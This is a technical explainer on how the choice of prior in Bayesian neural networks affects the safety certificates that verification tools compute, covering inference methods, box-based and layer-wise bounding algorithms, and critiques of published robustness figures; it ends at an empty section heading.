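# How prior choice in Bayesian neural networks shapes the safety certificates they yield

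## Bayesian neural networks, priors and posteriors

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, instead of a single value for each. It therefore represents many possible functions from inputs to outputs, some more probable than others given the training data, and the spread of their outputs is used to measure uncertainty. Verification tools can prove a bound on how likely these functions are to behave safely, for example that a function drawn from the distribution has at least a 95 per cent probability of being safe on every input in a given region. This proven bound is called a safety certificate. It depends partly on the prior, the distribution over weights that the designer chooses before seeing any data, because the prior helps determine which functions are probable after training.

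### A network as a function of its weights

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$ to every entry:

$$h^{(\ell)}(x) = \varphi\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}(x) + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h^{(0)}(x) = x.$$

Common choices for $\varphi$ are the hyperbolic tangent and the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. We can stack all the matrix entries and offsets into one vector $w$ and write the network as a function $f^w(x)$, whose output for any input $x$ is determined by $w$. A toy network that takes a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, passes it through 100 hidden units and scores ten classes already has 79,510 weights. Modern architectures have millions or even billions (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues,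 2023, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*).

Ordinary training searches for one weight vector $w$ that fits the data. Many different weight vectors fit about equally well but disagree elsewhere, and a single vector doesn't show this disagreement. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π and outputs a standard deviation with each prediction. Outside that interval its predictions go wrong, but the standard deviation grows, so a user has some warning.

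### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The Bayesian treatment asks the designer for two things. One is the prior $p(w)$. The other is the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, which measures how probable the observed labels would be if $w$ were the right weights. For a data set $D$ of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and on the assumption that the labels are independent once $w$ is known,

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

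In classification, each factor is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, after a softmax has turned its raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. In regression, it is usually the height of a Gaussian curve centred on the network's output. Wicker (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, shows that maximising these likelihoods amounts to minimising the standard training losses, cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression.

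Bayes' rule then combines the two:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The denominator, called the evidence, is the same for every $w$ and only normalizes the distribution.

In the log-posterior, the log-likelihood is a sum of $n$ terms that grows with the data, while the log-prior $\log p(w)$ stays fixed, so the prior has little influence in a model with few parameters and plenty of data. This holds less reliably for neural networks. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, notes that many applications violate the regularity conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which underlies this result, and that the prior can strongly influence the posterior when data are finite and there are very many weights.

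To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior. In practice the integral becomes a mean over $M$ sampled weight vectors:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_m).$$

Suppose three sampled networks classify a photograph as either a speed-limit sign or a warning sign, and they give "speed-limit sign" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.7. If all misclassifications are equally bad, the best decision is the class with the highest average probability, so the system chooses "speed-limit sign", even though the third network alone would have chosen "warning sign". For regression under squared loss, the best decision is the mean output.

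### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to compute for any one weight vector, because one pass over the data gives the likelihood and the prior is a formula. The evidence is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the weights at once. Approximating it on a crude grid with ten values per weight would take $10^{79{,}510}$ passes over the data for the toy network above. Statisticians often avoid such integrals by using a conjugate prior, which combines with the likelihood to give a posterior of the same family as the prior. However, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) remark in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* that no Bayesian neural network of interest has a conjugate prior.

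The shape of the posterior adds to the difficulty. Reordering the 100 hidden units of the toy network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function. Under a prior that treats the units alike, every weight vector with high posterior density therefore has around $10^{158}$ copies with the same density elsewhere in weight space. So practitioners use one of several methods to compute an approximate posterior, written $q(w)$, and use it in place of the exact one.

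Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) assumes that all weights are independent, usually with a Gaussian for each, and looks for the means and spreads that bring $q(w)$ closest to the posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave the version that became standard, Bayes by Backprop. It minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big],$$

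where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term penalises distance from the prior and the second favours fit to the data; the evidence has dropped out, since it is a constant. At each step the algorithm draws random noise $\varepsilon$, sets every weight to $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ordinary gradient descent. That only doubles the number of parameters. The price is that $q(w)$ cannot represent correlations, for instance a pair of weights where one may grow only if the other shrinks.

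The Laplace approximation treats the weights found by ordinary training as the peak of the posterior. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves there and fits a Gaussian that is narrow in directions of steep curvature and wide in flat ones. The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so practical versions simplify it. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) keeps only the diagonal and also replaces the network with its linear approximation around the peak. The Laplace approximation does not capture the posterior's shape away from that peak.

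Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape, gives a particle a random push, simulates its frictionless slide for a fixed length of time, and takes the point it reaches as the next candidate sample. An accept-or-reject step corrects for the simulation's numerical errors, and then the particle gets a fresh push. HMC needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule, which is easy to compute, and if it runs long enough, its samples follow the exact posterior. But Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, report that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips and presented the result as a research tool rather than a practical method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy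 deep learning* (2026) still treats those runs as the gold-standard reference.

Sampling now takes less compute. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that newer samplers, when started from a good solution found by optimisation, take about as long to run as the optimisation did, and they list results on image networks of 11 to 73 million weights. They also argue that the accept-or-reject step takes more compute at this scale than its benefit justifies, so the faster samplers tend to be less exact than HMC.

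The simplest option is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. These deep ensembles often work well, though Sommer and Rügamer caution that they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. Particle methods try to fix this by moving each network towards regions of high posterior density while a repulsive term pushes it away from the others. The repulsion can act on weights or on outputs. The case for outputs, as Cheng and colleagues explain, is that two very different weight vectors may implement nearly the same function, so networks with diverse weights can still make nearly the same predictions.

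### The default prior

Nearly everyone starts from the same prior, an independent Gaussian with mean zero and a common variance on every weight:

$$p(w) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(w_j;\, 0, \sigma^2).$$

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, call this isotropic Gaussian the de facto standard but say it is unclear whether it reflects anyone's true beliefs about weights. The reasons for using it are mostly practical. Its log-density is $-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds the peak of the resulting posterior. Arbel and colleagues state that there is no theoretical evidence for preferring it to other priors, but *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) finds no strong evidence that it is particularly bad.

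This prior is informative in high dimensions, although people often call it uninformative based on low-dimensional intuition. Fortuin points out that a standard Gaussian in many dimensions concentrates its mass in a thin spherical shell. With $\sigma = 1$ and $d$ weights, the length of a random draw is close to $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large $d$ is. For the toy network, the length is typically within one or two of 282. Practically no probability lies near the all-zero vector, even though the density is highest there.

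A larger difficulty is that people have beliefs about functions, not weights. They may believe that the output should vary smoothly, or that a slightly rotated photograph should keep its label. A prior over weights implies a prior over functions, which can be sampled by repeatedly drawing $w$ and plotting $f^w$, but the implied prior can differ from what the designer expected. Tran and colleagues drew every weight from a standard Gaussian in networks with hyperbolic-tangent units and 2, 4 and 8 layers. As depth grew, the sampled functions flattened towards horizontal lines. A designer who chose unit variance for the deepest network because it seemed noncommittal would in effect be assuming, before seeing any data, that the output hardly depends on the input.

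A network's architecture shapes its prior over functions as much as the formula for the prior over weights does. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) gives a minimal example in which replacing the ReLU with a sigmoid changes the distribution over functions, even though depth, width and weight distribution stay the same. Wicker calls deriving a distribution over weights from a desired property of functions an open problem, and *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for Laplace approximations, calls a good prior on weights "virtually impossible" to formulate. One response is to specify the prior over functions directly, typically as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose smoothness and scale the designer sets by hand.

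Specialists disagree about how serious this is. Cheng and colleagues write that the default "is not a neutral modeling assumption". Sommer and Rügamer defend it as a reasonable choice that may even regularise large networks usefully, and they point to strong recent results with it. Those results concern predictive performance, though. A safety certificate is about the worst input in a region, and good average predictions do not by themselves establish good behaviour there.

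### What a safety certificate is

Neural networks that do well on test data can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the output. Ruling out such failures requires a specification, which consists of an input region $A$ and a set $S$ of safe outputs. A network with weights $w$ meets the specification if $f^w(x)$ lies in $S$ for every $x$ in $A$. Ideally $A$ would contain every input that looks the same to a human, but Wicker concedes that there is rarely a tidy formula for this region. The usual substitute is a box containing all images whose colour values each differ from the original by at most some small amount.

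Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give an example with a Bayesian network that separates speed-limit signs from warning signs. They took a photograph of a 50 km/h sign and let each colour value move by up to 2/255, two steps on the usual 256-step scale. The network must classify every image in the resulting region $A$ as a speed-limit sign. The photograph has 2,352 colour values with up to five allowed settings each, so $A$ contains as many as $10^{1644}$ distinct digital images, too many to test individually. They instead proved that the averaged probability of "speed limit" never falls below 0.81 anywhere in $A$. With two classes, any probability above 0.5 decides the classification, so the region contains no adversarial example. For a nonsense sign, they also certified that the network stays uncertain, by proving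 that no class could reach a probability of 0.75 anywhere in the region around it.

That example certifies the averaged prediction, and through it decision robustness ($D_{\text{safe}}$), meaning that the decision stays safe across all of $A$. A certificate can also concern the population of networks, through probabilistic robustness:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(A, S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w \sim q(w)}\big(f^w(x) \in S \ \text{for all } x \in A\big).$$

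The decision can be safe even when $P_{\text{safe}}$ is below 1. If $A$ contained only the photograph that the three networks above scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the decision would be safe, but $P_{\text{safe}}$ would be 2/3.

A posterior certificate is a proven bound on either quantity, which a tool obtains by checking whole boxes of weights at a time. The bound is sound if it is never on the wrong side of the true value, given the distribution $q(w)$ that went in. Soundness involves no check on where $q(w)$ came from, and a good deal happens before that point. The designer chooses a prior and a likelihood. An inference method, sometimes with a temperature setting that sharpens the posterior, turns them and the data into a weight distribution. Only then does the verification tool compute its bound, and someone uses the bound to decide whether to deploy the system:

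prior → likelihood → inference method → weight distribution → certified bound → decision

The proof covers one arrow in that chain, the one from weight distribution to certified bound.

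## How a safety certificate is computed from a posterior

A verification tool takes a finished weight distribution $q(w)$ and a specification as input. It must then prove something about infinitely many networks and an enormous set of inputs at once.

### Formal definitions

Wicker and colleagues take the input region $A$ to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every input, and define the safe set by linear inequalities on the outputs, $S = \{y : Cy + d \ge 0\}$. "Class 3 must outscore every other class" fits this form, because each comparison $y_3 - y_j \ge 0$ is linear. So does "the prediction must stay within 5 units of the target". As before, $P_{\text{safe}}(A,S)$ is the probability that a network drawn from $q(w)$ gives an output in $S$ for every $x$ in $A$. For the averaged decision $\hat y(x)$, the condition is:

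$$D_{\text{safe}}(A,S) \text{ holds if } \ \hat y(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } x \in A.$$

The decision $\hat y(x)$ in regression is the mean output $\mathbb{E}_{q}[f^w(x)]$. In classification, it is the class $c$ with the highest mean softmax probability $\mathbb{E}_{q}[s_c(f^w(x))]$. A tool can prove that the decision is $c$ throughout $A$ by finding a lower bound on the mean probability of $c$ that exceeds an upper bound for every other class.

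$P_{\text{safe}}$ is a strict measure because a network counts only if it is safe on all of $A$. Suppose 100 equally probable networks each misclassify exactly one input in $A$, a different one for each network. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0, although at least 99 of the networks are right at any given input in $A$.

### From a probability to a region of weights

For a given specification, every weight vector is either safe or unsafe. Let $H$ be the set of safe ones:

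$$H = \{w : f^w(x) \in S \ \text{for all } x \in A\}.$$

"The sampled network is safe on all of $A$" and "the sampled $w$ lies in $H$" describe the same event, so they have the same probability:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(A,S) = \int_H q(w)\,dw.$$

A question about network behaviour has become a question about how much posterior mass lies in a region of weight space.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to draw. The network is $f^w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$, and its weights follow independent standard Gaussians. The only input in $A$ is $x = 1$, and an output is safe if it is at most 1. The output is $w_1 w_2$ if both weights are positive and 0 otherwise. So $H$ is the whole plane except the part of the positive quadrant above the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and integrating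 the Gaussian over $H$ gives $P_{\text{safe}} \approx 0.948$.

For a real network, $H$ has thousands or millions of dimensions and a boundary that nobody can write down. Even deciding whether one weight vector belongs to $H$ is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ can be computed from only part of $H$. In the two-weight example, the square where both weights lie between −3 and 1 is entirely safe and holds 0.706 of the probability. Two rectangles where one weight lies between 1 and 3 and the other between −3 and 0 are also safe, and each adds 0.078, so $P_{\text{safe}} \ge 0.862$. Unsafe regions give an upper bound in the same way. When both weights lie between 1 and 3, the output exceeds 1 (except at one corner, which has zero probability). That square holds 0.025 of the probability, so $P_{\text{safe}} \le 0.975$.

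### The box algorithm

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, automated this search for safe boxes:

1. Draw a weight vector from $q(w)$.
2. Build a box around it by letting every weight vary independently, up to $\gamma$ standard deviations either way.
3. Push the input region $A$ and the weight box through the network together, layer by layer. The result is a range that contains every output that any input in $A$ and any weights in the box can produce.
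4. Keep the box if this range lies inside $S$, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat $N$ times, then add up the probability of the kept boxes, counting any overlap only once.

The total is a sound lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ however the boxes were chosen, because every kept box lies inside $H$. A poor choice of boxes only makes the bound lower. The networks in a discarded box may still be safe, since the range from step 3 is usually wider than the true range of outputs. A larger margin $\gamma$ makes each box wider, so the box holds more probability but is more likely to fail the check.

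The 2023 extension by Wicker and colleagues adds upper bounds. A box of weights is unsafe if there is one input in $A$ for which every network in the box gives an output outside $S$. The algorithm searches for such an input with an adversarial attack on the sampled network, then propagates that input and the weight box through the layers. If the entire output range lies outside $S$, the algorithm subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound.

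Adding the probabilities of overlapping boxes counts the shared part twice. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so its probability is easy to compute, and subtracting the probabilities of all pairwise overlaps from the sum gives a valid lower bound.

### Propagating intervals through a layer

Most of the proof is in step 3. Its simplest version, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. Tools for ordinary networks do this only for the inputs. In a Bayesian neural network the weights vary too, so both factors are uncertain in each product $Wz$ of a weight and an input. The product's smallest and largest values always occur when each factor is at one of its limits, so checking four products is enough.

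Consider a neuron with two inputs, $z_1 \in [0.4, 0.6]$ and $z_2 \in [0.2, 0.4]$. The weight box allows $W_1 \in [0.9, 1.1]$, $W_2 \in [-0.6, -0.4]$ and an offset $b \in [-0.05, 0.05]$. The four corner products for the first input are 0.36, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.66, so $W_1 z_1 \in [0.36, 0.66]$. For the second input, $W_2 z_2 \in [-0.24, -0.08]$. Adding the lower limits and then the upper limits gives

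$$W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + b \in [0.07,\ 0.63].$$

The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to each limit gives the range of its output. Both limits are positive here, so the range stays $[0.07, 0.63]$ and becomes an input to the next layer.

With the weights fixed at the middle of their ranges, the result would have been $[0.2, 0.5]$. If we double the width of the weight box, the range after the ReLU becomes $[0, 0.76]$. A specification requiring this neuron's output to stay below 0.7 would pass with the original box and fail with the doubled one.

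The bounds for a single neuron are exact, but they loosen over layers because interval arithmetic ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy an input $x \in [0,1]$, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[-1, 1]$, as if one copy could be 0 while the other is 1.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs and weights instead of two constants. In the example, both neurons remain expressed in terms of $x$, and the difference cancels. Two steps of the computation are not linear, the activation function and the product $Wz$. The algorithm encloses the activation between two straight lines. For the product it uses inequalities such as

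$$Wz \ \ge\ W^L z + W z^L - W^L z^L,$$

where the superscript $L$ marks a lower limit. This holds because $W - W^L$ and $z - z^L$ are both non-negative, and so is their product. Linear bounds are usually tighter but cost more. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Wicker and colleagues measured running times about five times as long as with intervals.

### How much probability a box holds

Step 5 is easy for a mean-field Gaussian posterior. Because the weights are independent, the probability of a box $R$ with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ is a product with one factor per weight, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are that weight's mean and standard deviation:

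$$P(R) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j\sqrt{2}}\right) - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j\sqrt{2}}\right)\right].$$

Here erf is the error function, which is used to compute areas under the Gaussian curve. Each factor is the chance that one weight falls within its limits.

The product makes large networks hard to certify. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean holds 98.76 per cent of a single Gaussian, but a weight vector is in the box only if all its weights are in range. For 1,000 weights, the probability of that is $0.9876^{1000}$, or about 4 in a million. Even if every network in the box is safe, the box gives a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ of only 0.000004. Widening the box to 4 standard deviations either side raises the probability inside it to 94 per cent. The table gives this probability for one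 box centred on the posterior mean, the best possible position. The middle column is for the toy image classifier described earlier, with 100 hidden units.

| Half-width of box | 1,000 weights | 79,510 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 standard deviations | 0.0004% | below $10^{-431}$ | below $10^{-5427}$ |
| 3 standard deviations | 7% | below $10^{-93}$ | below $10^{-1174}$ |
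| 4 standard deviations | 94% | 0.6% | below $10^{-27}$ |
| 5 standard deviations | 99.9% | 96% | 56% |

The algorithm centres its boxes on random draws from the posterior, which reduces the probability they contain. With 1,000 weights, some coordinates of a typical draw lie two or three standard deviations from their means. A box extending 4 standard deviations either side of that draw contains only about 1 per cent of the posterior probability, compared with 94 per cent for the same box centred on the posterior mean.

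Drawing more boxes helps little. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. Batten and colleagues argue that, for boxes of a fixed width, the number must grow exponentially with the number of weights. The table supports this, since at 3 standard deviations the 79,510-weight network would need more than $10^{93}$ boxes.

So the boxes have to be wide, and their absolute width depends on the posterior. Suppose an output neuron receives 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight has standard deviation $\sigma$. A box of 4 standard deviations lets each weight move by $4\sigma$. Interval propagation must allow for all the weights moving in the same direction, which shifts the output by up to $400\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.00001$ that is 0.004, which hardly matters. For $\sigma = 0.1$ it is 40, enough to overwhelm most classification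 scores. In a random draw, the weights' deviations mostly cancel out, and the output's standard deviation is only $10\sigma$, or 1. The bound gets much looser as the posterior widens because the box includes coordinated shifts that almost never occur.

Batten and colleagues report that the digit-recognition networks from the 2020 paper had posterior standard deviations of around $10^{-5}$, so those Bayesian networks were close to ordinary ones, which affects how to read the published results. They also trained two networks with larger standard deviations, around $10^{-3}$.

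They also found an error in the code released with the 2020 paper. For each weight, the code computed the probability that the weight fell within the limits of any kept box, then multiplied these probabilities across the weights. If there were two weights and the kept boxes were $[0,1]\times[0,1]$ and $[1,2]\times[1,2]$, the code would count the whole square $[0,2]\times[0,2]$ as safe, although nobody had checked half of it. Batten and colleagues regard the method as correct but the published values of $P_{\text{safe}}$ as large overestimates.

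The formula raises a similar doubt about the traffic-sign certificate of 0.81. Wicker and colleagues report computing it for a network with 471,000 weights, using three boxes with a margin of 3 standard deviations. If all the weights are independent Gaussians, three such boxes together hold less than $10^{-550}$ of the posterior probability, so they cannot yield a lower bound of 0.81. Either the settings or the calculation must have differed from the description. The number illustrates what a certificate looks like, but it would be unwise to rely on it as a proven property of that network.

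### Bounding the averaged prediction

To bound the averaged prediction with boxes, there is no need to sort them into safe and unsafe. For disjoint boxes $J_1, \dots, J_N$, the algorithm finds the lowest probability that any network in each box gives to class $c$ anywhere in $A$, and weights it by the probability of the box:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[s_c(f^w(x))\big] \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(J_i) \min_{x' \in A,\; w \in J_i} s_c\big(f^w(x')\big) \quad \text{for all } x \in A.$$

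In practice, the algorithm replaces each minimum with a lower limit, which it computes by giving class $c$ its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Because softmax probabilities lie between zero and one, it treats networks outside the boxes as giving class $c$ a probability of zero for the lower bound and one for the upper bound.

Suppose the boxes hold 90 per cent of the posterior, and within them the probability of "speed limit" always lies between 0.8 and 0.95. The averaged probability is then at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and at most $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955$. With two classes, 0.72 is enough to certify the decision. If the boxes held only half the posterior, the lower bound would be 0.4, which is too low to certify it.

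Regression is harder because the output may have no upper or lower limit, in which case there is no worst value to assign to the networks outside the boxes. This formula then gives no finite bound on the mean, however small the total probability of those networks, unless something else limits the output.

### When the posterior is a list of samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a list of weight vectors instead of a formula. Wicker and colleagues treat this list as the entire posterior. Each weight box shrinks to a single point, which has probability $1/M$ when there are $M$ equally weighted samples. The tool then only has to propagate the input region, as it would for an ordinary network. This removes the captured-mass problem and the looseness caused by wide weight boxes. In the collision-avoidance experiments, computing a bound took 0.073 seconds on average, compared with 0.544 seconds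 for the variational posterior.

The resulting bound is sound only for the samples. If 97 of 100 sampled networks pass, then $P_{\text{safe}} \ge 0.97$ for a system that chooses among those 100 networks or averages them. The same calculation proves nothing about the continuous posterior they came from, because any finite set of points has zero probability under it. If 2 per cent of the exact posterior is unsafe, 100 independent draws would miss the unsafe part with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 per cent. Successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated, so the risk can be higher in practice.

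### Estimates with an error probability

Statistics offers a way to generalise from samples to the distribution behind them. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw networks one at a time and check each with a verification tool for ordinary networks. The proportion that passes, $\hat p$, estimates the true probability $p$. They fix two numbers in advance, a tolerated error $\theta$ and a tolerated chance $\delta$ of exceeding it, and require

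$$\mathrm{Prob}\big(|\hat p - p| > \theta\big) \le \delta.$$

The Chernoff bound guarantees that the proportion of sampled networks that are safe is within $\theta$ of the true probability, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, once the number of sampled networks exceeds $\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$. With $\theta$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.075, as in the paper's experiments, 292 networks are enough. The algorithm recalculates the required number after every draw and can stop earlier if the proportion is close to 0 or 1. It needs fewer than 200 networks when the proportion is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

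The formula does not include the number of weights, so a network with a million weights needs no more samples than one with a thousand, although each check takes longer. Lowering $\delta$, the chance of a wrong answer, from 0.075 to one in a million raises the requirement only from 292 networks to about 1,290. The number is much more sensitive to $\theta$, which sets the precision, and halving $\theta$ quadruples it.

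Wicker and colleagues object that such guarantees may not suffice in safety-critical settings because they can fail, while the box bound holds with certainty. But a bound of nearly zero is of little use even if it is certain, and for a large network with a wide variational posterior, the statistical estimate will often be more informative. Its guarantee covers only the sampling error, however, so the check on each network has to be reliable as well. Cardelli and colleagues used adversarial attacks for that check in their largest test, on a traffic-sign network with about 4.3 million weights, but an attack that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

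### Growing boxes to fit the safe region

Batten and colleagues keep the box algorithm but vary the width of the boxes. Their first method starts with a small box around each sampled weight vector and expands it in steps until the safety check fails, then keeps the last box that passed. This sets the width automatically for each image. Their second method also uses the network's gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would move the output. It extends the box further in directions that move the output away from the unsafe region or, at least locally, leave it unchanged. For example, weights that feed an inactive ReLU have no local effect, so the box can often extend far along them.

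They compared both methods with fixed boxes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave every method the same budget of linear-propagation runs, tuned the width of the fixed boxes by grid search, and corrected the error in the 2020 code. The table shows the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The input change is the amount by which each pixel may vary.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Input change | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
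|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 128 units | 101,770 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 of 512 units | 407,050 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 of 150 units | 141,910 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| 2 of 512 units | 669,706 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 of 1,024 units | 1,863,690 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gains are large for networks with one hidden layer and modest for those with two, even though the two-layer tests allow much smaller input changes. No method certifies anything at 1.9 million weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gradient method raised the average from 22.0 to 35.6 per cent. However, only the last three layers of that network were Bayesian, and the input change was zero, so the certificate covered only the unaltered photographs.

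The averages also combine very high and very low bounds. For the network with one layer of 256 units, 89.1 per cent of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9 per cent or below 0.1 per cent. The captured-mass calculation suggests one reason. In a network of this size, a box goes from holding almost none of the posterior mass to almost all of it as its half-width grows from 4 to 5 standard deviations, so a slightly larger safe region can raise the bound sharply. For one CIFAR-10 image, using the gradient raised the bound from 36.5 to 97.8 per cent.

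### Averaging layer by layer

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid boxes of weights altogether. Their method bounds the averaged prediction using dynamic programming, which breaks a large problem into a chain of smaller ones. Let $V_k(z)$ be the expected final output when the values entering weight layer $k$ are $z$. For a network with $K$ hidden layers, the method works backwards from the output:

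$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(W_K z + b_K)\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_k\big(\varphi(W_{k-1} z + b_{k-1})\big)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the softmax for classification and the identity for regression. The last function in the chain, $V_0(x)$, is the averaged prediction for input $x$. The recursion is valid when the weights of different layers are independent, as they are in a mean-field posterior.

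Each step handles the randomness of only one layer. For fixed $z$, the sum entering each neuron is Gaussian with a known mean and variance, and the expected value of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian has an exact formula. The functions $V_k$ are still too complicated to compute exactly, so the method bounds each one above and below by piecewise linear functions. It also bounds the contribution of the Gaussian tails, which lets it handle regression without ignoring any part of the posterior.

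The advantage comes from averaging over the weights instead of assuming the worst weights in a box. In the example with 100 inputs equal to 1, the average output equals the output at the mean weights for any $\sigma$, while the worst weights in a box of 4 standard deviations shift the output by $400\sigma$.

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with an earlier method that cuts off every weight's Gaussian at 3 or 5 standard deviations and ignores the rest. In a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, a cut at 3 standard deviations leaves only 0.1 per cent of the posterior. BNN-DP covers the whole posterior and still gave much tighter bounds on fully connected networks. On data from a simulated robot arm, with two hidden layers of 256 units, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.97 for BNN-DP and 2,716 for the earlier method with a cut at 3 standard deviations. On MNIST,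 with one hidden layer of 512 units, BNN-DP certified pixel changes of up to 0.0131, compared with 0.0073 for the earlier method. Across the MNIST networks, BNN-DP took 15 seconds on average, while the earlier method took more than 800.

Deep networks remain a problem. On a noisy sine wave, with three hidden layers of 256 units, the gap was 14, far larger than the wave's range, even though the inputs could change by only 0.0005. On small convolutional networks, the earlier method certified somewhat larger pixel changes, but only for its truncated posterior. BNN-DP also gives no bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, because averaging at every layer discards information about which individual networks are safe.

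## What the certified probability refers to

Suppose a tool certifies $P_{\text{safe}} \ge 0.99$ for a specification about steering a car. The proof establishes that a deployed network drawn from $q(w)$ will meet the specification with at least 99 per cent probability. If the network stands for physics that nobody knows exactly, $q(w)$ must also describe that physics well before we can conclude that the car has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying on the road.

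### When the network is the deployed system

If the software draws its weights from $q(w)$, then $q(w)$ is a property of the software, like the odds in a card-shuffling program. The certificate is true of the resulting system even if the designer chose a bad prior. A different prior would produce a different system, and the tool could compute a true bound for that system too.

The certificate has to match the way the system runs. With $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.99$, a system that draws one network and keeps it has a 99 per cent chance of making a thousand safe decisions in a row within the region $A$. If it draws a new network for every decision, the certificate guarantees only a $0.99^{1000}$ chance, or about 0.004 per cent, that all thousand are safe.

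A system that averages its networks' predictions needs a different certificate. Suppose 90 per cent of the networks give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.51, and the other 10 per cent give it zero. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, but the averaged probability is 0.459, so the system picks the wrong class. Wicker and colleagues therefore recommend bounding the averaged prediction to certify correctness, and bounding $P_{\text{safe}}$ to certify how far the sampled networks agree.

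In their aircraft study, the network is the system, and it chooses one of five turn advisories when another aircraft approaches. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million small boxes, each with a known correct advisory, and reported $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98 for 74 per cent of them. As with the traffic-sign certificate, this figure is doubtful because the weight boxes they describe hold far too little of the posterior. But whether the network gives the correct advisory is a well-posed question even if the posterior can't be trusted, because the correct advisories come from the data set.

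### When the network stands for something unknown

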